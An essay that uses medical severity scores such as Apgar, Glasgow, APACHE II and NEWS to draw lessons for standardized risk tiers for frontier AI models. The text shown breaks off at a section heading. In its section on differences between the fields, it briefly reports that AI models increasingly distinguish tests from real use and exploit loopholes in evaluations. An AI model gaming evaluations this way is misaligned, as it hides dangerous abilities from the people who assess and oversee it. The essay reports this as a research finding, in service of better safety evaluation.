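# What medical severity scores teach about standardized risk scores for frontier AI models

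## Medical severity scores and AI risk tiers

A severity score is a number for how ill a patient is. A clinician calculates it by rating or measuring a few separate observations, called items, and combining them. Doctors have used such scores since the 1950s, and researchers have had decades to compare them with patient outcomes. Developers of frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time) now do something that looks similar. They sort their models into risk tiers, each with its own safeguards, but the tiers differ from company to company. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, argue that outsiders can hardly check whether a model has crossed a line because companies often rely on internal tests. They propose a common minimum with a shared way of measuring. Some doctors want the same for their own field.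 *The case for an international severity of illness scoring system* calls for one intensive-care score that works across countries.

No published study seems to have directly examined how much of what medicine has learned about its severity scores applies to a common scale for AI risk. Any lesson drawn from medicine is therefore an inference, and it holds only if the differences between the two fields don't invalidate it.

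### One newborn, five signs

The Apgar score, which the American anaesthesiologist Virginia Apgar published in 1953, is simple enough to calculate by hand. Someone in the delivery room scores each of five signs 0, 1 or 2 one minute after birth, and again at five minutes.

Take an imaginary girl born at term. At one minute her heart beats 120 times a minute, but her breathing is slow and irregular. She grimaces when a nurse suctions her mouth and does not cough or cry. Her arms and legs are slightly bent. Her body is pink, her hands and feet blue. The key in StatPearls (2024), an online reference work for clinicians, gives her these ratings:

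| Sign | 0 | 1 | 2 | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | no heartbeat | under 100 a minute | over 100 a minute | 2 |
| Breathing | none | slow, irregular, weak or gasping | vigorous crying | 1 |
| Response to stimulation | none | grimace | cry, cough or sneeze | 1 |
| Muscle tone | limp | some tone and bending | active movement | 1 |
| Colour | pale or blue | pink, with blue hands and feet | pink all over | 1 |

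Her total is 6. Four minutes later she is crying, kicking and coughing at the catheter, and she scores 9. She loses a point because her hands are still blue, but this is no cause for alarm, since most infants still get only 1 for colour at five minutes.

StatPearls classifies Apgar scores of 7 to 10 as reassuring, 4 to 6 as moderately abnormal and 0 to 3 as low. Someone has to choose these cut-offs, the scores at which a different category or action applies. *A Proposal for a New Method of Evaluation of the Newborn Infant* (Apgar, 1953) classified 8 to 10 as good, 3 to 7 as fair and 0 to 2 as poor, so a score of 7, now considered reassuring, was then only fair.

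Adding the ratings together also loses information. Five signs with three possible ratings each can combine in 243 ways, and 45 of those combinations give a total of 6, though a few of them are hardly possible in a living child. Every sign has the same weight in the total, although Apgar thought heart rate was the most important of the five and colour by far the least satisfactory.

### Four jobs

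A score can describe a patient's state, predict an outcome, trigger an action, or compare institutions and their methods. *Pneumonia severity scores in resource poor settings* divides the uses a little differently. It lists four aims, three of which end with someone acting, such as a ward nurse calling a senior doctor. The fourth is comparing hospitals. Doctors have tried using the Apgar score to describe, predict, trigger action and compare, with uneven results.

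The girl's score of 6 summarizes her condition at one minute, and we can't infer anything from it about her next week.

Apgar said she wanted a simple grading that doctors could use to compare obstetric practices, kinds of pain relief for mothers and the effects of resuscitation. In her series from the Sloane Hospital for Women in New York, babies born by caesarean section had an average score of 8.0 when the mother had spinal anaesthesia and 5.0 when she had general anaesthesia.

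Comparisons between hospitals need to account for the fact that some receive sicker patients. *How to use intensive care unit scoring systems* explains that intensive-care scores such as APACHE and SAPS combine a patient's chronic conditions, vital signs and laboratory results into one number, which an equation then converts into a risk of dying in hospital. Analysts divide a unit's actual deaths by the number expected from these risks to get the standardized mortality ratio, which *Using the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Common Data Model* describes in detail. If a unit treats 200 patients whose predicted risks average 10%, the expected number of deaths is 20. If 25 patients die, the ratio is 1.25, a possible sign of poor care. According to *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality*, insurers may use such adjusted death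 rates to choose providers, and outside agencies may use them to accredit hospitals.

Prediction was a minor part of Apgar's paper, included to check whether the scores were roughly right. Of 65 babies who scored 0 to 2, nine died (14%). Of 182 who scored 3 to 7, two died (1.1%), and of 772 who scored 8 or more, one died (0.13%). The score separated groups of babies well, but it was much less useful for predicting whether a single baby would die, since 56 of the 65 in the lowest-scoring group lived. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists state in *The Apgar Score* that the score does not predict an individual newborn's death or neurologic outcome, and that nobody should use it to do so.

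The Apgar score has a limited role as a trigger. US resuscitation guidelines, as summarized in StatPearls, tell staff not to use it to decide whether a baby needs help, because a baby who is not breathing needs help before the first minute is up. A five-minute score below 7 does trigger further scoring every five minutes for up to 20 minutes. Yet the same StatPearls article says Apgar designed the score to assess the need for intervention to establish breathing, which is not the purpose she stated in 1953. This mistake in a current reference work suggests that the purposes of even the best-known score in medicine are easy to confuse.

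### Discrimination, calibration and inter-rater reliability

Discrimination is how well a score ranks those who will have the bad outcome above those who will not. In a random pair of babies from Apgar's series, one who died and one who lived, the one who died was usually in a lower band. The usual measure of discrimination, the c-statistic, is the share of such pairs that a score puts in the right order. A value of 0.5 is no better than a guess, as *Perioperative risk scores* notes, and 1 is perfect. With ties counted as half, Apgar's three bands have a c-statistic of about 0.90, which is high but based on twelve deaths.

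Calibration is how closely a score's predicted risk matches how often the outcome occurs. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives the example of a model that puts one patient's risk at 7% and another's at 1%, when the true risks are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the patients correctly, but a doctor who took the 7% at face value would underestimate the risk by a factor of ten. An Apgar total cannot be judged for calibration until somebody attaches a probability to it. Attaching Apgar's 14% to any baby who scores 0 to 2 today would assume that newborn care has not changed since the early 1950s, when she calculated that figure from 65 births.

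Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different raters give the same case the same score. In *Combining activity and grimace scores reflects perinatal stability*, Tuttle, Roberts and colleagues (2024) had seven neonatologists rate muscle tone and grimace in silent video clips of 78 very premature babies, each clip 5 to 20 seconds long. On a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the doctors reached 0.72 for grimace and about 0.65 for tone, which Tuttle, Roberts and colleagues call strong. The measure reflects whether raters put the babies in the same order, so one doctor could be consistently stricter than the rest and barely lower it. Raters can also agree well on a score that predicts poorly, as neither sign, taken alone, predicted how much breathing support a baby went on to need.

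The four jobs depend on these properties to different degrees, so a score's success in one job is weak evidence that it will suit another. A description needs reliability above all. A prediction also needs calibration if anyone is going to act on the percentage. A trigger needs a score that separates patients well around the cut-off, and some evidence that the action helps. Comparing hospitals is the most demanding job, because staff at different hospitals must rate patients the same way and the predicted risks must be accurate for each hospital's mix of patients.

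### From a capability threshold to a risk tier

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organization METR. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of these documents as a set of if-then commitments: if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer will take certain measures.

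Suppose a developer worries that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Its staff first describe who might try, which steps they would fail at without expert help, and where a model might provide that help. They then define a capability threshold, which is an ability that requires stronger safeguards once a model has it. For example, the threshold might be that the model can meaningfully help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological agent.

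Testers then measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they already have. For example, they might give the same planning task to novices with and without the model. They also need good elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, because a weak attempt makes the model look safer than it is.

If the results meet the threshold, or if the developer cannot rule out that they do, the model goes into a higher risk tier, a category the developer has tied in advance to particular safeguards. These could be tighter security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run), filters on dangerous requests, and monitoring of users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a paper from an industry body, separates this step from a later decision about whether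 the risk that remains with the safeguards in place is low enough to release the model or train it further. If the risk is too high, the developer holds the model back.

A capability threshold is like a cut-off on the Apgar score, and a risk tier is like a band of scores. But AI risk tiers usually have no equivalent of Apgar's total score. Staff mostly assign a tier by judging a set of test results against a one-sentence description of the threshold.

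A risk threshold, by contrast, limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, without referring to what the model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The two nuclear thresholds create three tiers. An AI risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the likelihood of a cyberattack of a given cost by more than a given number of percentage points.

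The same model can fall on different sides of the two kinds of limit. Picture one that clearly passes the weapons threshold above. On an isolated computer, open to a handful of trusted staff, it adds little risk of misuse; as a free download it may add a great deal. Its abilities are identical in both cases. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the more principled of the two, because they concern the harm itself, but judge present estimates of AI risk too unreliable to settle decisions. Their advice is to use risk thresholds in setting capability thresholds, and then to decide mainly by the latter. (Some company documents use "risk threshold" for what is, on these definitions, a capability threshold.)

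AI risk tiers involve the same four jobs as medical severity scores. A capability test describes a model, a risk threshold depends on a prediction, a tier triggers safeguards, and a common scale would allow comparison between developers. The step from description to prediction is unreliable for AI models, whereas medicine makes it by counting what happened to patients.

### Differences between the two fields

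Within seven and a half months, Apgar had scores for just over a thousand births at one hospital, including twelve deaths. AI tiers mostly concern harms that are rare or have not happened. Nuclear engineers can often start from a component's past failure rate, whereas numerical estimates of frontier AI risk, where they exist, often come from consulting experts, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) add that other dangerous industries improved by learning from accidents, but some AI harms could be global or irreversible, leaving no chance to learn from the first one. Nobody can currently check the calibration of a biological-weapons tier as analysts check that of an intensive-care score. Cyberattacks are a partial exception, because attackers already use AI and analysts can at least estimate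 the losses. Anterola and colleagues could provisionally calculate expected harm for cyber risk, though many of the inputs are their own assumptions. They found the evidence on biological risk too thin for any number.

An AI developer often rates its own model, even though a higher tier may mean delay and expense. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that there were no standardized external audits of compliance with these frameworks, and no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk was acceptable. Medicine differs only in degree, because hospital staff also score patients whose results reflect on their own work. Apgar was pleased to notice a "competitive spirit" among the obstetric staff, who took great pride in a baby with a high score.

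Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Newborns cannot tell that they are being scored, so lessons from the Apgar score will help least with this problem.

Inter-rater reliability should be easier to measure for AI models than in a delivery room. Two doctors who disagree about a baby's condition in its first minute cannot observe that minute again, but separate teams can test identical copies of one model as often as they like, provided that developers give them access.

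## How simple clinical scores were built and adopted

Doctors and nurses use the Glasgow Coma Scale to grade consciousness after a brain injury, and APACHE II to grade how ill patients in intensive care are. On ordinary wards in Britain, they use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) to spot patients who are getting worse. Clinicians chose the items for these three scores and for Apgar's, and set the points largely by judgment.

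### What the makers wanted

Before 1953, doctors compared newborns by timing the first breath or the first cry, or by calling the baby mildly, moderately or severely depressed. Apgar objected that babies whose mothers had received too much of a depressant drug often breathed once and then stopped for many minutes, and that some babies left the delivery room without having cried properly. She also thought words like "mild" and "moderate" left too much to the person judging. The idea of adding several findings into one total predated her score, and she noted that researchers had recently used it to judge the treatment of drug addiction.

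The neurosurgeons Graham Teasdale and Bryan Jennett published the Glasgow Coma Scale in 1974. In *Development of Glasgow Coma and Outcome Scales*, Jennett (2005) recalls that in 1970 the Glasgow team set up a study of severe head injuries with colleagues in the Netherlands and the United States. They needed to compare groups of patients with similarly severe injuries, but the literature offered 14 descriptions of altered consciousness, with anything from 3 to 17 levels.

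Intensive care units also had difficulty describing their patients to one another, because a diagnosis alone does not indicate how ill someone is. Wagner and Draper's *Acute physiology and chronic health evaluation (APACHE II) and Medicare reimbursement* traces the first APACHE score to 1978, when its developers wanted a way to describe groups of intensive-care patients and evaluate their care.

NEWS is the only one of the four scores designed to trigger action. The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, convened the working party that wrote *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)* (2012). Hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS), and sometimes wards in the same hospital, were using different early warning scores, so a nurse who moved between them could misread a familiar-looking number. The working party's chairman, Bryan Williams, wrote that finding the best system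 was only part of the task, and that there were "huge advantages" in everybody using the same one.

| Score | Stated purpose | Items and range | Who set the points | Data behind the first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apgar (1953) | Compare obstetric practices, pain relief and resuscitation | 5 signs, 0 to 10 | Apgar | 1,021 scored newborns at one hospital |
| Glasgow (1974) | Grade brain injuries in an international study | 3 responses, now 3 to 15 | The Glasgow team | Tests of whether observers agreed on the wording |
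| APACHE II (1985) | Describe and compare intensive-care patients | 12 measurements, age and chronic illness, 0 to 71 | A group of intensive-care doctors | 5,815 admissions at 13 hospitals |
| NEWS (2012) | Detect decline and trigger a response | 6 measurements and use of oxygen, 0 to 20 | The working party, adjusting an earlier score | A large database of vital signs from Portsmouth |

Only 12 of the 25 newborns who died during Apgar's study had a score. Records were missing for 16% of births, mostly those with little or no anaesthesia, which Apgar regretted because those babies would have made the best control group.

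### Choosing the items

Apgar listed every objective sign of a newborn's condition and kept the five that staff could judge easily without getting in the way of the baby's care. She tried rating at different times before settling on sixty seconds after birth. At first two observers did nearly all the scoring, but she found that the anaesthesia trainee at each delivery could score accurately enough.

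The Glasgow team rejected words that were hard to define, such as "semi-purposeful", and some that were in common use, such as "obtunded" and "obstreperous". They wanted terms that nurses and people with little English could apply, and they tested candidate terms by having observers describe the same patients at the bedside or on video. They also kept eye opening, movement and speech separate, so a nurse can still rate the first two when a breathing tube prevents a patient from speaking.

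The first APACHE used 34 measurements, which its developers cut to 12 for APACHE II. They looked for measurements that were objective and reliable, covered the main organs, and were already common in intensive care. They counted missing measurements as normal. Wagner and Draper defend this by arguing that intensive-care staff seldom leave a seriously abnormal value unmeasured, which seems fair for the first day in a unit that tests nearly everything.

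The NEWS working party was just as practical. It included blood oxygen because finger-clip sensors had become cheap and portable. It left out urine output because nurses do not measure it in most patients. It also left out age, even though older patients are at higher risk, because it saw no good evidence for any particular number of points.

Dropping 22 measurements doesn't seem to have made APACHE less accurate. Wagner and Draper report that the shorter version, APACHE II, tracked hospital survival slightly better than the original. But APACHE II also added points for age and chronic illness to the total, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of dropping measurements.

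### Setting the points

Three babies in Apgar's study had heart rates above 140, which her scale did not cover. She was puzzled, but gave them the full two points for heart rate. She also kept colour worth up to two points, even after the deaths in the study had persuaded her that it mattered little one minute after birth.

The Glasgow scale at first had no numbers. Its makers added them a year later so that they could predict outcomes statistically. The year after that, they split one of the movement levels in two, which raised the score of a fully alert person from 14 to 15. Movement now counts most in the total because it has six levels, while speech has five and eye opening has four. As with the Apgar score, patients with the same total can be in different conditions. In one intensive-care study that Jennett cites, death rates among patients with a total of 7 ranged from 0 to 20%, depending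 on which responses made up the total.

A group of experienced intensive-care doctors agreed on how many points APACHE would give each abnormal value. In APACHE II, a breathing rate of 12 to 24 a minute scores 0, 25 to 34 scores 1, 35 to 49 scores 3, and 5 or fewer scores 4. The score also adds 15 minus the patient's Glasgow total, so a deeply unconscious patient gets 12 of the possible 71 points from that item alone. *APACHE II* (1985), the paper that presented the finished score, reported that higher totals went with a higher risk of death in hospital, both overall and within many common diseases.

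The NEWS working party started from ViEWS, a recent score built on the Portsmouth database, and made small changes based on clinical opinion. Two of the people behind that database then found that NEWS was as good as the best existing scores at distinguishing patients who died within 24 hours from those who did not.

For example, an imaginary woman with a chest infection is on a ward, awake and breathing ordinary air. The points come from the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), the chart for NEWS2, the revised version of the score.

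| Measurement | Her value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 a minute | 2 |
| Blood oxygen | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | no | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118 | 0 |
| Pulse | 104 a minute | 1 |
| Consciousness | alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.6°C | 1 |

No single value here is alarming, but the total is 5, the cut-off for an urgent response in the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017). A score of 3 on any single item also triggers an urgent review, whatever the total. The working party added this rule because a sum can hide one extreme value among several normal ones.

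A fitted score takes its weights from patient records. *Perioperative risk scores* describes the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool, which predicts death within 30 days of an operation from six facts known beforehand. Its developers used records of over 16,000 patients from many UK hospitals and fitted the weights by logistic regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best match predicted probabilities to actual deaths. In patients set aside for checking, the c-statistic was 0.91. Because the score is a probability, analysts can check its calibration directly. A 2020 update combined the six facts with the clinician's own estimate of the risk, which raised the c-statistic from 0.90 to 0.92.

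### Half a century of newborn deaths

The twelve deaths Apgar reported were too few to prove much. In *The continuing value of the Apgar score* (2001), Casey, McIntire and Leveno used far more data, from 151,891 births at one public hospital between 1988 and 1998. They counted deaths in the first 28 days and used the score at five minutes after birth, whereas Apgar had used the score at one minute.

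| Five-minute score | Deaths per 1,000, born at term | Deaths per 1,000, born early |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 244 | 315 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.2 | 5 |

The gap between the rows is very large, although about three-quarters of the term babies with the lowest scores survived. Some doctors had proposed replacing the score with a laboratory test, the acidity of umbilical cord blood, because it is more objective. Casey and colleagues compared the two and found that, among term babies, the risk of death was about 1,460 times as high with a score of 0 to 3 and about 180 times as high with very acidic cord blood. These figures depend on the cutoff chosen for each test, so they don't prove that the score ranks all babies better, but they make it hard to argue that a laboratory test must predict death better than five quick observations.

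A Scottish study of about a million births between 1992 and 2010, summarized by NEJM Journal Watch, found the same pattern. Low five-minute Apgar scores were associated with a 359-fold risk of death in the first week and a 30-fold risk in the next three weeks.

### Why equal weights do nearly as well

In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes addressed the general question of how a score with such crude points can work. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) cites him for the finding that totals with equal weights often predict about as well as totals with the best possible weights.

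For example, suppose staff rate three signs 0, 1 or 2, where higher is worse, and the ideal weights are 3, 2 and 1. There are 27 possible combinations of ratings, which form 351 pairs. Adding the ratings without weights puts only 10 of those pairs in the wrong order. In one such pair, the first patient has ratings of 2, 0 and 0 and the second has 0, 1 and 2. Their weighted totals are 6 and 4, but their unweighted totals are 2 and 3. Unweighted addition more often creates ties, giving 53 pairs the same total although the ideal weights would separate them.

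The problem is smaller in real patients, because their signs tend to worsen together. Suppose each of the three signs has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the other two. (Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, and 1 is perfect.) The ideal total then has a variance of 25, the plain total has a variance of 6, and their covariance is 12. Their correlation is 12 divided by the square root of 25 × 6, or 0.98. If the ideal total has a correlation of 0.60 with the outcome, the plain total has a correlation of 0.60 × 0.98, or about 0.59. If the signs varied independently, it would be 0.56.

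In practice, analysts also have to estimate those ideal weights from a sample, and in a small sample the estimates fit noise. The twelve deaths in Apgar's data were too few to estimate five weights reliably. Equal weights have no estimation error, so they can even predict outcomes in new patients better than fitted weights do.

Equal weights work only if every item points in the right direction and the items have roughly comparable scales. If one item matters far more than the others, equal weights understate its importance. A score's performance therefore depends mostly on the choice of items and cut-offs, and patient data can help with that choice too. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues had a language model propose yes-or-no rules, kept those that patient records supported, and gave each rule one point. Across eight prediction tasks, these checklists discriminated about as well as more flexible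 models.

### What simplicity costs

The best recent measure of how much accuracy simple scores lose comes from Yale. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared three simple point scores with three commercial AI products on 362,926 admissions to seven hospitals. It tested how well each score identified patients who would die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours. One of these outcomes occurred in 4.6% of admissions.

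| Score | Type | c-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI | 0.895 |
| NEWS2 | points | 0.831 |
| NEWS | points | 0.829 |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 |
| MEWS (an older early warning score) | points | 0.757 |

The best-performing score, eCART, combines many small decision trees, which no nurse could work out by hand. Its modest lead over NEWS in the table makes a large difference on a ward. When Edelson and colleagues set eCART to be about as sensitive as NEWS at a cut-off of 5, it missed 66 more of the 16,693 patients who deteriorated but flagged 41,540 fewer patients, sparing staff an unnecessary call in about one admission in nine. Compared with NEWS at the higher cut-off of 7, eCART identified 1,473 more deteriorating patients while flagging fewer people overall.

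Greater complexity did not guarantee better performance, since the other two AI products did no better than NEWS. The gap between the two simple scores, MEWS and NEWS (0.072), was slightly larger than the gap between NEWS and the best AI product, eCART (0.066), so a hospital could gain as much by switching from MEWS to NEWS as by switching from NEWS to eCART.

Staff decide whether to move a patient to intensive care, though, and those who see a score may act on it. During the study, nurses at four of the seven hospitals were receiving alerts on their phones. Some good warnings may have prevented the events that would have shown they were right.

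*Perioperative risk scores* allows a rougher comparison in surgery, giving median c-statistics for predicting death after an operation. One of the simplest scores, in which the anaesthetist assigns the patient to one of six classes of general health, reaches 0.77, though anaesthetists often disagree on the class. POSSUM, with 18 items, reaches 0.82, and a 21-item calculator built on 1.4 million patients reaches 0.83. The studies behind these medians covered different patients and had a serious risk of bias, so the differences may not mean much.

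### Why hospitals took them up

Accuracy explains little of why the four scores spread. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues argue that many accurate models go unused because they need software and data that hospitals don't always have, and because no one can check their arithmetic at the bedside. The four scores avoid most of these problems. A trained person can work out a newborn's Apgar score with eyes, hands and a clock, and *The Apgar score has survived the test of time* (2005) reports that delivery-room staff learned its five signs without difficulty. APACHE II needs blood tests, but intensive care units were already doing them.

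Jennett gives nurses much of the credit for the adoption of the Glasgow Coma Scale. Filling in the coma chart was like recording temperature and pulse, which they already did. The team published two papers in a nursing journal within a year, and the scale became part of nurse training. Nurses outnumbered doctors ten to one and took the scale with them as they moved between wards and hospitals. A doctor on the telephone could understand a patient's condition from three numbers. By 2014, clinicians in more than 80 countries were using the scale, according to *What is the Glasgow Coma Scale?*, a page on the scale's own website.

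A shared vocabulary may go unused even when an official body issues it. In 1941 Britain's Medical Research Council published a glossary of 16 terms for head injuries, so that medical officers would describe patients in the same words when handing them on. Jennett found no evidence in later reports on war injuries that anyone had adopted it. Terms like "stupor" and "semicoma" were too hard to define.

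NEWS came with instructions for responding to a patient's score. Staff check a patient who scores 0 at least every 12 hours, and one who scores 5 or 6 at least every hour. At 7 or more, they monitor the patient continuously, and a team with critical-care skills comes at once. These instructions surely helped NEWS spread, but they can't be essential, since the Glasgow scale spread without any and guideline writers added them later.

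Official backing mostly came after a score was already popular. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) reports that most NHS hospitals had adopted NEWS within five years, without any national incentive or directive. The charts were free, and more than 120,000 staff had completed the online training. NHS England endorsed the score only after this, aiming to make it standard in hospitals and ambulances during 2018/19. Williams recalls that developing the score was fairly easy compared with persuading the champions of other scores to give up their own. Research funders also promoted the Glasgow scale when they began to require it in studies of coma.

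Most of this history comes from the people who made the scores, and it covers only scores that succeeded. Simplicity seems to have been necessary for success, but it was clearly not enough, because many simple scores were never widely used. A member of the NEWS working party had reviewed 33 early warning scores of the same general type, and nearly all were easy to use and based on routine measurements.

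Popularity also doesn't show that a score is good. The working party admitted in 2012 that the evidence behind early warning scores was "somewhat limited and certainly not optimal", and that few of the scores already in use had been formally evaluated. There was no agreed way to validate a score. If patients did badly, the score might have failed, or the staff might have responded too late. Edelson and colleagues describe the Epic index as the most widely available of the AI scores, but it had not been formally vetted, and it had the highest share of false alarms of the six scores at both cut-offs.

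### Which AI scales would spread

If AI risk scales spread in the same way, the most likely to succeed would use results that developers already produce, define them in terms that engineers and officials would apply the same way, and state what must happen next. Current risk tiers already do the last of these, because each has its own safeguards. The measurements are harder to get. A nurse can count a patient's breaths in a minute, but an uplift study needs recruits, a control group and a lot of time, so a scale that required one for every new model would probably have many blanks. The APACHE developers could treat a blank as normal because doctors rarely skip a test when they suspect trouble, but an AI developer may have a commercial reason not to test.

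AI also has no equivalent of the nurses who spread the Glasgow scale from ward to ward. The twelve companies that had safety frameworks by the end of 2025 are more like the hospitals that each defended their own early warning score. Because there are so few companies, one regulator or a few large customers could quickly settle which score they all use, and a score might have to be mandated before it becomes popular rather than after.

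Equal weights are attractive for an AI scale built from rated items because they require no record of past harm. Someone still has to show that a worse rating on each item goes with greater risk, and for newborns that required data on deaths. Adding up the ratings is also risky where one ability could be enough for a catastrophe. A model that could guide a novice to a biological weapon would get a low total if it were harmless on the other nine items of a ten-item scale. An AI scale would need something like the NEWS rule, under which one extreme rating triggers a response whatever the total.

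## Agreement between clinicians: the rater studies

To measure inter-rater reliability, researchers have several people score the same patients independently. The raters may examine real patients a few minutes apart, watch the same videos or read the same written cases. The simplest measure is the percentage of patients on whom two raters agree exactly, but a high percentage can mean very little. On a ward where almost everyone is at low risk, two nurses who rated every patient "low" without examining anyone would agree perfectly.

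### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, the usual remedy, allows for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of patients on whom the raters would agree if each assigned ratings at random, in the same proportions as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

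Suppose two doctors sort 100 patients into low and high risk. They both rate the same 70 patients low and the same 10 high, so they agree on 80. Each also gives a high rating to 10 patients whom the other rates low, so each rates 80% of the patients low. If they assigned ratings at random in these proportions, both would say "low" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of patients and "high" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. That is a fairer summary than 80%, because at least one doctor rated 30 patients high-risk and both did so for only 10 of them.

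Kappa depends on the mix of patients as well as the raters. If each doctor had called half the patients low-risk, chance agreement would have been 0.5, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. For scales with more than two levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement.

*Inter-rater reliability of paediatric emergency assessment* (Heal, Cotterill and colleagues, 2020) tested a new score that helps staff decide whether a child needs admission to hospital. At two emergency departments and an urgent care centre in north-west England, the child's usual nurse and a research nurse each made the same observations within ten minutes. Among 88 children, the weighted kappa was 0.98 for temperature, 0.84 for heart rate and 0.71 for breathing rate. It was 0.62 for blood oxygen, although both nurses read it off a device and their readings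 mostly differed by less than two percentage points. Nearly all the children probably had readings close to 100%, so even small differences between the nurses' readings would be large compared with the differences between children.

The nurses agreed least when they judged how worrying the child looked overall. The usual nurse had a low-level concern about 31 children, and the research nurse had no concern about 29 of them. Heal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.30 for this item, using a version that adjusts for very uneven ratings. Ordinary kappa, calculated from the same counts, is 0.04, which is hardly better than chance. The adjusted kappa was over 0.9 for breathing difficulty and behaviour, but few of the children had abnormal signs that the nurses could disagree about.

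### Newborns on video

Apgar thought her score was very repeatable. *Enhanced Monitoring of the Preterm Infant during Stabilization in the Delivery Room* quotes her finding that independent raters' scores never differed from the agreed score by more than one point.

*Interobserver variability of the 5-minute Apgar score* (O'Donnell, Kamlin and colleagues, 2006) found much more disagreement. The researchers showed 42 doctors and nurses at a Melbourne hospital ten-second clips of 30 newborns, filmed five minutes after birth. The babies ranged from extremely premature to full-term, and some were receiving more help than others. The observers rated breathing, muscle tone, response to stimulation and colour, while the researchers took the heart rate points from a monitor the observers couldn't see. Scores for the same baby varied widely, and the observers disagreed on all four signs and about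 healthy babies as well as sick ones.

The staff who attended the births had given scores averaging 2.4 points higher than the observers' scores. A gap of that size could raise a baby's score from 5 to above 7, the cut-off for repeat scoring. The delivery staff had more information than the observers, who saw only ten seconds of film. They were also scoring the results of their own work, and the comparison can't separate honest differences from deliberate overscoring.

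The seven neonatologists in the study by Tuttle and colleagues agreed much better on muscle tone and grimace. They worked from written criteria for each rating and saw only clips with a clear view of the baby. Tuttle and colleagues used 78 of their 229 videos, excluding some because of a poor view, whereas delivery-room staff also have to score babies who are hard to see.

Raters also do badly with written cases. *Systematic review of Apgar scores & cyanosis* (Fair, Furness et al., 2024) describes an American study in which 90% of nurses gave a total score even when the description left out a sign such as heart rate. The nurses got the right total between 19% and 57% of the time, depending on the case. In interviews for another study, staff said they gave a 9 or 10 to any baby who was alert and crying, without assessing each sign. Scoring habits seem to differ between countries too. The share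 of newborns with a perfect 10 is 9% in one European country and 93% in another, a far bigger difference than the babies' health could plausibly explain.

### Pink all over

Apgar was right to have doubts about colour. The Melbourne group later showed 27 clinicians videos of 20 newborns and asked whether, and when, each baby turned pink. Only one baby looked pink to all 27. The blood oxygen level at which a baby first looked pink to an observer ranged from 10% to 100%. Watching in person may not help much. In a 1973 study that Fair and colleagues summarize, observers thought a baby's hands looked blue in 46% of cases in which blood oxygen was above 90%.

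The top Apgar rating for colour, "pink all over", does not describe many healthy babies with dark skin. Edwards, Wheatley and colleagues (2023), in *Associations between provider-assigned Apgar score and neonatal race*, examined the records of 977 births at a Chicago hospital, including 553 Black babies. The Black newborns had about half the odds of a higher colour rating at one minute (odds ratio 0.52), after adjustment for prematurity, complications and the chemistry of umbilical cord blood. Their total scores were also lower at one and five minutes. Yet their cord blood was almost exactly as acidic as the other babies', which suggests that they were in similar condition.

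Edwards and colleagues also report that staff admitted full-term Black babies to intensive care more often. That result is less certain, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.94 to 1.77) includes 1, which would mean no difference. The pattern in the scores extends beyond one hospital. In US birth records for 2016 to 2019, *Hidden in plain sight in the delivery room* found that the odds of a five-minute score of 10 were less than half as high for babies with two Black parents as for white babies.

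A biased item can make the same total mean different things for different patients. Fair and colleagues describe a study of 6.8 million full-term American babies in which 0.42% of Black babies and 0.25% of white babies had a five-minute score of 0 to 3. In this lowest band, 54 in 1,000 Black babies died in their first four weeks, compared with 72 in 1,000 white babies. If some Black babies lose a point for colour that a white baby in the same condition would keep, the lowest band will include some who are healthier than their score implies. Fair and colleagues think differences in scoring are the most likely explanation, though they don't treat the question as settled. Babies with low scores still had a higher risk of death in every ethnic group.

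MSD Manuals' current *Apgar Score* page notes that the colour item may be less useful for non-white newborns and that the lips, tongue and mucous membranes may be more reliable places to look. In a small Australian study, tongue colour indicated low oxygen about as well in non-white babies as in white ones. *A review of the current policies and guidance regarding Apgar scoring* found that many guidelines still use the words "pink", "pale" and "blue".

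### From items to totals

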